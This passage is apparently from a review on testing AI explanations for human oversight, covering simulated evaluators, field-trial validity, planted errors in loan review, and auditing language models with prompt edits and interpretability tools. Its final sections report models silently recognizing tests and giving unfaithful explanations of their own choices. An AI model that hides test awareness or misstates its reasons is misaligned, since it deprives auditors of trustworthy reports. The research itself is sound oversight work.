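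The evidence that a simulation score can replace the decision outcome is weak. The SimEvals did best with TreeInterpreter and third best with the fraud model's score alone, and the analysts did the reverse. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only .2. The SimEvals' ordering matches that of the fraud model, which used no explanations. The model's regret varied because each condition used different purchases, some of them harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong. The SimEvals' ordering may therefore reflect differences between the sets of purchases rather than between the explanations. Both the SimEvals and the analysts did worst with LIME, but this may also be due to the purchases.

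SimEvals also gave little information about individual decisions. Their outputs predicted which purchases analysts would decline only about as well as the fraud model's score did.

In theory, SimEvals should find no benefit here, whether or not people benefit. A SimEval given the whole transaction resembles the ideal reasoner described by Guo and colleagues, so with unlimited training data it should do equally well with or without the explanation. A human analyst who cannot take in all 112 features of a transaction might still benefit from a list of six.

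SimEvals are better suited to measuring how much information an explanation retains when it replaces the case. When Martin and colleagues removed the transaction details, regret rose only from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter, but from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. The retailer could use this result to choose a shorter display that might save time, but it would still have to check that analysts can work with it.

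### Language models as simulated participants

Unlike SimEvals, which are trained to give the right answers, a language model can be prompted to answer as a person would. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five earlier human studies on 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They compared the models' results with the human results using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

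| What participants did | What the researchers compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a rule and applied it to new cases | 3 conditions | .71 |
| Classified people's incomes, with or without an AI's help | 3 conditions | .67 |
| Improved a model by editing its training data | 3 conditions | .57 |
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended movie | 6 conditions | .76 |
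| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection | Cost of the advised changes | .51 |

The average over all five studies was .65, but three of the studies compared only three conditions, which have only six possible orders. A random order in those studies would score .5 or better half of the time. On the income task, nine of the 14 models scored exactly .5, and four reproduced the human order in full. All 14 correlations on that task were positive, but models trained on similar text may make similar choices, so the correlations are not 14 independent confirmations.

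The order of the human averages is uncertain too. Kenny and colleagues point out that not all the differences between those averages were statistically significant, but they treat the order as fixed when calculating their confidence intervals. Some models may therefore have scored well by matching an order that a repeat of the human study would not reproduce.

The income task comes closest to oversight, but its control condition had no AI. People and the best-matching models appeared to do best when they saw the AI's prediction with similar examples. As Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, comparing that condition with the control cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

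A model may be wrong about how well people do with each explanation and still rank the explanations correctly, if its errors are similar. Suppose people get 64% of decisions right with explanation A and 61% with B, and a model overestimates these figures by 10 and 15 points. Its estimates would be 74% for A and 76% for B, which is the wrong order. If people had scored 70% with A, the same errors would have left the order intact. Simulated participants are therefore most reliable when explanations differ greatly in their effects, and least reliable when a bank is choosing between two explanations with similar effects.

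Collecting more responses from a model does not solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses per condition usually gave a stable ranking, but they measured stability by agreement with the same model's full set of responses. A ranking can therefore be stable even if the model's predictions about people are consistently wrong. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside tests with people, for example to decide which explanations to include in a pilot study.

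### Validating a metric for one task

Computed metrics cost even less, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest making them more relevant through what they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers choose one task that people perform and check whether an automated metric predicts people's performance on it. They treat the idea that stability, or using few features, helps with that task as a hypothesis to test. A bank, for example, would have to show that shorter explanations reduce lending mistakes before rewarding developers for shortening them.

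Keeping the task fixed makes trials more comparable, so their results are more likely to fall near a single line. The proposal does not say how well a metric must predict performance before anyone relies on it. The trial-level R² and the surrogate threshold effect could serve as that standard. But the bank would need decision trials with its officers to calculate either one, and new trials for each new task.

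A validated metric can also stop predicting decision outcomes once developers optimize for it. If the bank computes the metric for thousands of explanations and picks the highest, that explanation may score far above any in the validation trials, where nobody has checked whether the metric still predicts decisions. Developers may also find changes that raise the metric without improving officers' decisions. The bank could reasonably use a metric to cut thousands of candidates to a handful, as long as it then measured its officers' decisions with those explanations.

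## Carrying a study result into the deployed setting

Suppose the bank tests an explanation on its own loan officers, using past applications with known outcomes, and the share of the model's errors they catch rises from 40% to 55%. This result is much better evidence than a prediction score, but it describes what the officers did during an experiment, with files that researchers chose and one version of the model. The bank still has to judge what the officers will do next year with live applications.

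### What changes when the system goes live

Officers might judge the model's advice more carefully once real money depends on it, since a wrong decision about a past loan costs nobody anything. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested a similar idea with 52 online workers. They diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

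When given the AI's advice, the second group spent longer on each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. Both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the threatening story may not have changed how much people felt was at stake. The AI also gave no explanations, so the experiment tested advice alone. The result is still a reason not to assume that officers will become more critical of the model when their decisions have real consequences.

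Workload changes too. At the online retailer described earlier, TreeSHAP explanations added 16 seconds to decisions that took 51 seconds with the score alone. An analyst who kept reading them would review about 430 purchases in an eight-hour day instead of 560. If her manager still expects 560, she has to skip some explanations or spend less time on the purchases themselves.

Most experiments never tell participants how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that only ten gave such feedback in any condition. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, they did 0.30 better, although the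 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

Perhaps people need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The bank's officers might not get useful feedback after deployment, because a borrower may take two years to default, and late or noisy feedback is hard to learn from.

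The model will probably make errors less often than in the experiment, because researchers often add extra ones to save time. The applicants will change with the economy, and the bank will update the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version throughout a trial, but the bank cannot use that version forever. An update may remove the errors that the explanation helped people notice and leave others that it hides, which is one reason a certificate should expire.

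### How people behave when they are not in a study

Economists have long debated whether people behave in experiments as they do elsewhere. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argue that behavior in a laboratory depends not only on money but also on moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who volunteers, and the size of the stakes.

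In a laboratory experiment by List, sports-card dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although no rule required it. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were part of an experiment. There, buyers who paid more did not reliably get better cards unless the dealer had a reputation to protect.

In the laboratory, the dealers behaved much as students do in similar games, so recruiting real professionals was not enough to show how they behaved at work. The bank should therefore not assume that a study is realistic just because its own officers took part.

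A study is likely to overstate how much loan officers use explanations. Reading an explanation takes effort, and an officer who knows that researchers are recording her may read more carefully than usual. The comparison with Levitt and List's work is imperfect, though, because they expect the largest differences between the lab and the field when a choice has a moral side, such as whether to cheat a buyer. Judging whether a recommendation is correct is mostly not a moral choice.

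List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, divides the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in everyday life into four parts:

laboratory effect − everyday effect = population + environment + awareness + participation

The population part arises when a study recruits the wrong people, and the environment part when the task or its rewards are artificial. The awareness part arises when people act differently because they know they are in a study. The participation part arises when people who agree to join differ from those who decline. For example, officers who like new technology may be the first to volunteer for a trial of explanations. List sorts experiments by how many of these parts they remove.

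| Type of experiment | Participants | Task | Aware of the study | Parts of the gap that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whoever is convenient | Artificial | Yes | All four |
| Artefactual field | The people of interest | Artificial | Yes | Environment, awareness, participation |
| Framed field | The people of interest | Natural | Yes | Awareness, participation |
| Natural field | The people of interest | Natural | No | None |

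Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments were laboratory experiments in this sense, although they ran online. The fraud experiments fall between an artefactual and a framed field experiment, because the analysts did a familiar job, but on past purchases whose outcomes no longer mattered.

Even a natural field experiment removes the gap only for the people and place it studies. In List's example, a retailer that experiments on its Atlanta customers in 2026 still has to work out what its Phoenix customers will do in 2030.

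List (2020), in *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?*, imagines a trial in which a prosecutor dismisses every study for failing to represent the whole world. He throws out Pasteur's anthrax experiment, for example, because all the sheep were white. The judge rejects this standard but requires researchers to report on four things.

| Condition | What the bank should report |
|---|---|
| Selection | How officers came to take part, and how they compare with the rest |
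| Attrition | How many dropped out or ignored the explanations, and why |
| Naturalness | How closely the files, deadlines and consequences matched daily work |
| Scaling | Which features of the trial must stay the same when every branch uses the display |

A result may depend on a study's small scale, which is easy to overlook. List describes a preschool program that might depend on having the 20 best teachers in town, and points out that a city would struggle to hire 2,000 equally good ones. Similarly, an explanation might work in the bank's trial because its designer spent an afternoon with each officer, which she could not do for the whole company.

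### Why some results carry over anyway

A study can be wrong about how well officers perform and still measure the benefit of an explanation correctly. Suppose being watched raises the share of errors officers catch by 10 percentage points, whether or not they have the explanation. In the trial, they would catch 50% of errors without the explanation and 65% with it, instead of 40% and 55%, but the difference would still be 15 points. List makes this argument in his imagined trial. Randomization cancels whatever affects both groups equally, so the difference between groups tends to carry over better than either group's level of performance.

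The argument fails if the setting changes the explanation's effect. If being watched mainly makes officers read the explanation, it will raise the share they catch only in the group given explanations, and the benefit measured in the trial will be too large.

List also cites Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, who tried to predict a job-training program's effect in one place from its effects in four very different places. He takes their work as some evidence that researchers can adjust for differences between populations.

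The Siemens experiment is also encouraging for explanation research, because heat maps helped online workers almost as much as factory workers. But both groups knew they were in a study, so the result addresses only the part of the gap that comes from differences between populations. That part may often be smaller than researchers fear. In his defense of laboratory experiments, List cites an analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues of 86 research projects, in which results varied more with choices about design and analysis than with the population studied. So a bank might learn more by making its test resemble daily work than by replacing every student with a loan officer.

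### How much published effects shrink

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, used trials of nudges to measure how published results compare with results in practice. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reworded letter about a benefit. They compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest US nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people.

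Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in studies published in journals, compared with 1.4 points in trials run by nudge units.

Most of this difference seems to come from selective publication rather than from moving a nudge into the real world. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of it, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large. If journals mostly publish significant results, the effects reported in published small trials will tend to be too large.

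Explanation research has the same weakness. For example, LIME's gain in Hase and Bansal's small study was the only significant result out of ten. Estimates like this tend to shrink in larger repeats of the study, even in the same laboratory. Nothing suggests that gains from explanations would shrink by the same factor as gains from nudges, but a bank should doubt a large published gain before it blames its officers for failing to reproduce it.

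Experience may help people judge how much to discount a study's result. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that most forecasters overestimated the effects the nudge units found, while practitioners who ran nudges predicted them almost perfectly.

Some programs lose their benefit altogether. Scared Straight, which more than 30 US states ran between 1978 and 2015, brought at-risk teenagers into prisons to meet inmates. Conversable Economist's *The generalizability problem the natural field experiments answer* (2026) reports that 80–90% of the teenagers in the pilot stayed out of trouble, but that the program did not work at scale and crime rose in some places. The pilot figure alone could not show how many would have stayed out of trouble without the program. For the same reason, a trial of explanations needs a comparison group that sees only the AI's recommendations.

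### Reweighting the food experiment

When a study and the deployed system differ mainly in how often certain cases occur, the bank can adjust the result arithmetically. In the food experiments, when the AI was wrong, people made correct decisions 63% of the time with examples and 48% with rules. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse with examples (78% against 81%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, far more often than most deployed systems are.

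If e is the AI's error rate, average accuracy is

examples: .78 × (1 − e) + .63 × e

rules: .81 × (1 − e) + .48 × e

so the lead of examples over rules is .18 × e − .03.

| AI error rate | Examples | Rules | Lead of examples | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the study) | .743 | .728 | .015 | .750 |
| 16.7% | .755 | .755 | 0 | .833 |
| 5% | .773 | .794 | −.021 | .950 |
| 1% | .779 | .807 | −.028 | .990 |

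Which explanation works better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Examples work better at the study's error rate, but rules overtake them when the error rate falls below about 17%, and lead by about 2 points when it is 5%.

The AI error rate at which examples overtake rules is very uncertain, because it depends on the small difference between them in cases where the AI was right. Treating each answer as independent gives a rough 95% interval for that difference, from 2 points in favor of examples to 8 points in favor of rules. Examples would be better at every error rate if the difference were 2 points in their favor, but if it were 8 points in favor of rules, rules would be better until the AI was wrong about a third of the time.

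The choice also depends on costs. If a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, examples are better when

k > .03 × (1 − e) / (.15 × e)

At a 5% error rate, examples are the better choice if a missed error is more than 3.8 times as bad as a wrong override. At a 1% error rate, it has to be more than 19.8 times as bad. A bank that considers a missed error five times as bad would therefore choose examples at 5% and rules at 1%.

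### What the reweighting assumes

This arithmetic is a simple case of transportability, a theory of when researchers can use an experiment in one population to calculate an effect in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark every variable that works differently in the two populations. From this "selection diagram" alone, a researcher can work out whether the calculation is possible and which measurements it needs. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) provide an algorithm that finds the formula for the calculation.

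For the food example, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over z

Here y is whether the decision is correct, x is the kind of explanation, and z is whether the AI is right. do(x) means that researchers set the explanation rather than letting people choose it. Quantities with an asterisk belong to the deployed system, and the others come from the study. The bank uses the study to estimate how accurate people are when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and uses its own records to estimate how often each case occurs.

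The formula is valid if knowing whether a decision came from the study or the deployed system does not help us predict the decision once we know which explanation the person saw and whether the AI was right. *SCM and meta analysis* (2021) writes this condition as Y ⊥ S | X, Z, where S marks the setting. The condition has the same form as Prentice's criterion for surrogates.

The table gives a reason to doubt this condition. In the table, at a 5% error rate, people reject about a fifth of the AI's correct answers and score far below the AI alone. Anyone who worked with such an accurate system for a month would probably start to trust it more, so they would wrongly override it less often but also miss more of its errors. In the diagram, the error rate would affect people's trust, which would affect their decisions. The formula leaves out this path.

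The remaining errors may also differ in kind. The simulated AI in the food study confused churros with sweet potato fries, a mistake people can spot in a photograph. An AI that is wrong only 5% of the time may no longer make such obvious mistakes. The bank could separate obvious errors from subtle ones and reweight each group, but each participant saw only three errors with each kind of explanation, too few to estimate either group well.

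Finally, the formula applies only when the task and the people stay the same, so reweighting results from food photographs can't show what loan officers will do with credit files. The bank would have to start from a trial with its own officers, then reweight the results to adjust for a new error rate or a different mix of applicants.

### Running a trial on live cases

Before anyone sees the explanations, the bank can run the model on live applications while officers decide without seeing its output. This shows how often the model is wrong on current applicants and how often officers would have disagreed with it. It also gives the bank the P\*(z) needed for the reweighting. It cannot show how officers will respond to the model or its explanations.

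In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian hospital's AI project for 18 months. The AI estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Regulators had not approved it for clinical use, so the developers showed clinicians each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's treatment, an arrangement close to silent running. The clinicians then told the developers what they needed. They trusted the predictions once a simple graph let them compare the AI's assessment with their own, and they did not need an explanation of how the AI worked internally.

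This arrangement protects patients and records an independent human judgment for every case. But only nine infants took part, and one in ten infants in the screening program has the condition, so the group would have included about one infant with it. The study shows what three clinicians found useful, but it doesn't show whether the graph helps anyone catch an error.

To measure an explanation's effect, the bank has to choose at random who sees it.

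A lender could randomize applications, so that each officer sees the explanation on some files and only the recommendation on others. Her decisions with and without explanations could then be compared. But if she learns from the explanations that the model doesn't use seasonal income, she will apply that knowledge to the other files too. The trial would measure only the benefit of having the explanation on the screen and would miss the benefit of what she learned from it.

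The bank could randomize officers, which captures their learning but puts different people in each group. Officers also talk to each other, so those without explanations may hear what the other group has noticed. *Principles and Guidelines* advises choosing a unit of randomization that keeps such influences within one group. The bank might therefore assign whole branches.

In a crossover trial, each officer works with the explanations for some weeks and without them for others, in random order, so differences in skill between officers don't distort the comparison. This design works badly for explanations that teach, because officers who start with them would keep part of the benefit after the display is removed, and the measured effect would be too small. The bank can check for this by comparing officers with and without explanations in the first period alone.

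A staggered rollout suits a bank that intends to give everyone the explanation display eventually. The bank might switch on explanations in two randomly chosen branches each month and compare those branches with the ones still waiting. Because the number of branches with explanations grows each month, anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the display, so the analysis has to compare branches within the same month. A model update halfway through would be especially likely to distort the results, because most of the decisions made with explanations would then come from the new version.

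List's work on natural field experiments suggests keeping such trials close to everyday work. The bank's officers will notice a new display, but the bank can introduce it like any other software change and use the records it already keeps. According to Conversable Economist, List holds that an ethics board should approve such studies beforehand and that people who do not know they are being studied should face only the kinds of choices they would normally make.

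### Outcomes that nobody sees

In defending laboratory experiments, List names four conditions for a valid trial. Researchers must assign the treatment independently of how people would respond to it, and people must receive the treatment assigned to them. One person's treatment must not affect another's results. Researchers must also observe the outcome for everyone. A live trial of loan decisions violates this last condition, because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

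Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. For example, if a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether the defendant would have missed a court date if released. In child welfare, an investigation may prevent the harm that an AI tool predicted, so a good outcome does not show that the investigation was unnecessary.

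Suppose the model recommends approving 2,000 applicants, and the bank randomly assigns half of them to officers who see an explanation. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 870 | 850 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 65 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 50 | 85 |

The default rate among approved loans falls from 8.4% to 7.1%, but this alone doesn't show that decisions improved. An officer could lower the default rate by rejecting many good applicants along with a few bad ones, so the bank needs to know how many of the extra 35 rejected applicants would have repaid.

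It can find out on average. Because it assigned applicants at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would default. Officers with the explanation approved 15 fewer of these people, so they must have caught about 15 more. By the same reasoning, they turned away about 20 more people who would have repaid. The explanation is worth having if a default costs the bank more than 1.33 times what it earns from a good loan. (With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce such differences, so a real trial would have to be larger.)

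The bank still cannot calculate what share of the model's errors its officers caught. The 50 applicants rejected without the explanation might all have repaid, which would mean officers caught none of the errors, or all have defaulted, which would mean officers caught 50 of 130, or 38%. The bank can learn from randomization how the explanation changed the number of errors caught, but not the total number caught. A bank that wants to set a minimum catch rate for oversight therefore needs more information.

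To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a bank can approve a small random sample of those its officers would have turned down. A bank can afford this for small loans, but a court or child-welfare agency usually cannot take the equivalent risk with people's safety. If the bank assigns files to officers at random, it can also use repayment on loans approved by lenient officers to estimate whether some of the applicants rejected by stricter officers would have repaid. This method does not help with applicants whom every officer would reject.

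### When errors are too rare to count

A trial needs about 173 model errors in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of errors caught, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, each group of officers has to review about 17,300 applications to see that many errors.

This calculation treats every error as independent, but errors that the same officer reviews are not. A careful officer will catch most of hers and a hurried one will miss most of hers. Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if all officers are equally likely to catch an error and 1 if each officer catches either all of her errors or none. The number needed rises to

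173 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of errors each officer reviews. If the bank has 20 officers in each group, it needs the following numbers.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors per group | Applications per group at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | 17,300 |
| .02 | 205 | 20,500 |
| .05 | 290 | 29,000 |
| .10 | 1,153 | 115,300 |

If ρ is above about .116, no number of applications is enough. Reviewing more applications would measure these 40 officers' performance more precisely, but the bank still could not tell whether the explanation made the difference or one group had better officers. If the bank had 40 officers in each group and the correlation were .10, it would need about 27,400 applications per group instead of 115,300. Recruiting more officers therefore helps much more than reviewing more applications. A crossover trial also avoids most of the problem, because it compares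 each officer's decisions with and without the explanation.

The bank needs a sample that contains enough errors, and its reviewers have to be able to recognize them. At a 1% error rate, a random sample of 1,000 files will contain about ten.

### Planting errors in the queue

The bank can get more errors by planting them, much as airport security already does with threats. Software inserts images of fake weapons or explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether she caught the threat. Because the airport knows where each fake threat is, it can measure how many the screeners find without waiting for a real one. The screeners also get the prompt feedback that a loan officer lacks.

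If the bank planted one error in every 50 files, it would need 8,650 files per group to collect 173 planted errors, half as many files as it would need at a natural error rate of 1%. It would also know the right answer for each planted error, so unseen outcomes would no longer be a problem.

Planting errors for a test of explanations is harder than inserting a picture of a gun, because each error needs an explanation. If the bank changed a recommendation from "reject" to "approve" but kept the original explanation, officers would see reasons to reject the applicant and notice the contradiction at once. The trial would then make explanations look far more useful than they are, because a real error usually comes with an explanation that supports it.

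A better method is to insert past applications on which the model was wrong, together with the explanations it generated at the time. The bank could also alter an input, for example by recording an income of $80,000 as $180,000, and let the model produce the recommendation and explanation. Altering inputs works only for errors caused by faulty data. An explanation that displays the income will help people catch such errors, but it may not help when the model has correct data and weighs it badly.

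Planted errors also change the work. One planted error in 50 files raises the error rate from 1% to about 3%, and officers who see errors more often may look harder for them. If they know some files are tests, they may also feel watched, which brings back the awareness problem. The bank can plant errors at a low rate over many months and compare how often officers catch them with how often they catch the few natural errors it discovers. If officers catch 70% of the planted errors and 30% of the natural ones, the planted ones are too easy to catch.

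The bank must also stop a missed error before it reaches a customer. Airport software can remove the fictional gun when the screener makes her choice, and a bank can cancel a planted recommendation before any money moves. Giving doctors false advice about a current patient would be riskier. A hospital would do better to add past cases to a radiologist's reading list, because a wrong answer about a past case cannot affect anyone's treatment.

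Sometimes the errors occur by accident, as when the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County miscalculated some of its risk scores. The hotline workers who caught some of these errors had no reason to think anyone was testing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also avoided the problem of unseen outcomes, because they could recalculate the scores to find the wrong ones.

That episode is evidence about AI advice alone, but a bank could use faults in its own systems to test explanations. For example, if the bank discovers that a data feed recorded the wrong incomes for a week when only some officers saw explanations, it can compare how many of that week's errors each group corrected.

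## Auditing language models when the true answer is unknown

Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language model that reads each application and writes a recommendation. The model recommends approving an applicant who has defaulted twice, and gives her steady job as the reason. An auditor suspects that a glowing letter from her employer led to the recommendation instead. If she defaults again, the bank will learn that the recommendation was wrong, but not why the model made it. Planting errors in the queue would not reveal the reason either, because that tests only whether someone notices a wrong output.

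AI developers face harder cases, in which nobody knows the true answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internals to judge whether the model had recognized a test without saying so. It is hard to say how far to trust these tools, because their results can't be checked against a known answer.

Researchers can instead test auditors and their tools on questions with known answers. They can edit a prompt and see whether the model's behavior changes, check whether a model's stated reasons predict its other answers, or train a model to have a secret trait and ask auditors to find it. The auditor is sometimes a person, but in most recent studies it is another language model. A tool that helps one may not help the other.

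### Editing the prompt

The bank's auditor could delete the employer's letter and run the model again. Because a language model can answer differently each time, she might compare 30 answers with the letter to 30 without it. If the approval rate falls from 90% to 10% without the letter, the letter affected the model's decisions.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behavior. The investigator then tries 10 to 15 edits to find the cause, at a total cost of about $2 per case. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short computer function, and 26 of its 30 answers misstated the range of numbers the function could produce. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigator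 renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers contained the mistake.

The researchers used these edits to test three interpretability tools. An AI predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

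Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use a tool that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features with short labels, a natural-language autoencoder describes activations in prose, and an activation oracle answers questions about them. The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not. Guessing would score .50.

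| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | .814 | .819 | .793 |
| With activation oracle | .810 | .810 | .784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | .808 | .812 | .654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | .812 | .809 | .746 |

No tool helped any predictor across 1,294 proposed edits, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus correctly identified 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and 81% of those that did not, up from 74%. The tool made Opus less ready to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which ones did. In signal detection measures calculated from these percentages, bias (c) rose from about 0.02 to 0.27, while sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from about 1.26 to 1.21.

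The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but an AI judge found that they stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior. In one example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated default setting in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he was famous.

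### When the edit test stands for real use

A good score on this test has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy because its questions have the same form as those auditors cannot check. Both concern why a model did something unusual. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool whose score on the test improves may be more reliable elsewhere, and that failure is a bad sign for harder cases. They acknowledge that this depends on how much the causes that can be found by editing prompts overlap with the causes auditors want to find.

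The overlap may be limited. The test covers only behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, but an auditor may worry about something a model does once in a thousand conversations. A model's recognition of a test also differs from a misleading variable name, because the idea "this is a test" may appear nowhere in the prompt. A tool that reports internal concepts could reveal that idea to an auditor who would not find it in the conversation. But these tools almost never supplied the causal link she would need to show that the idea caused the behavior. The results therefore cast more doubt on the tools' explanations of behavior than on their ability to detect what a model represents.

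The study also had no human predictors. Opus could read a long conversation in seconds and judge most edits correctly without help. A person might overlook the crucial line, and a tool that pointed to it could help her. But she might also get lost in separate descriptions of 32 points in the text, so the effect on human auditors is unclear.

Some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting causes that an auditor can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had done this, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from only a description of the behavior. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts, so an AI auditor might not have needed the tool. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the descriptions may have contained hints. They also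 did not ask any people to guess.

### Predicting a model from its written reasons

An auditor can also test whether a language model's written explanations predict its later answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced this test for free-form explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In their example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer the same way about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

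Human annotators read explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and predicted how the models would answer related yes-or-no questions. About 80% of their predictions were right. This figure does not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so annotators who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers might have done nearly as well. But the annotators did use the explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83% to 38%.

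The annotators also could not have identified the useful explanations by how plausible they sounded. Plausibility ratings correlated at only about .02 with the share of correct inferences. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about .38 with each other, so disagreement between raters does not explain such a weak correlation.

Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, supply the missing comparison by having the predictor answer both with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted their answers for real records that differed in no more than two features. Mayne and colleagues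 scored the explanations by the share of the predictors' errors they removed:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is .09 / .30, or .30. The models' gains ranged from .11 to .37. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer. Explanations therefore contain some information about how a model decides, at least when it judges short, structured records.

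These averages include some very misleading explanations. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in about 7% of cases with the leading models and 15% with the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

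The score also depends on which changes the researchers test. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the stated reason was the show's fame. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 answers. If they had changed only the other shows, an explanation based on fame could have predicted every answer despite giving the wrong cause.

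Explanations were less helpful in these open-ended conversations than on Mayne and colleagues' structured records. Models' ordinary explanations of their odd behavior did not help other AIs predict the effect of edits. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to write explanations like those in CHIVE's reports. The new explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which already did well from the conversation alone. A human expert might benefit like the weak predictors or be misled like the strong ones.

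Some evidence suggests that language models can replace people in these tests. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (chance-corrected agreement of .49 against .50). But the instructions told everyone to treat the task as logical inference from the explanation, so the study did not test whether they would doubt a suspicious explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that language models could often predict a classifier without any explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the simulator has the same architecture as the model it predicts, so it may pick up patterns that no person would notice.

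People and language models may also benefit differently from the same explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, but all the predictors were language models. A study that tests both, as Hong and Roth did with human users and language-model judges, can better show whether such gains carry over to people.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against judging an explanation on one run, because the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, even someone who understands it perfectly will predict only 90% of single answers correctly. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per question, so some explanations that seemed misleading may have accurately described what the model usually does.

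### Finding a hidden trait

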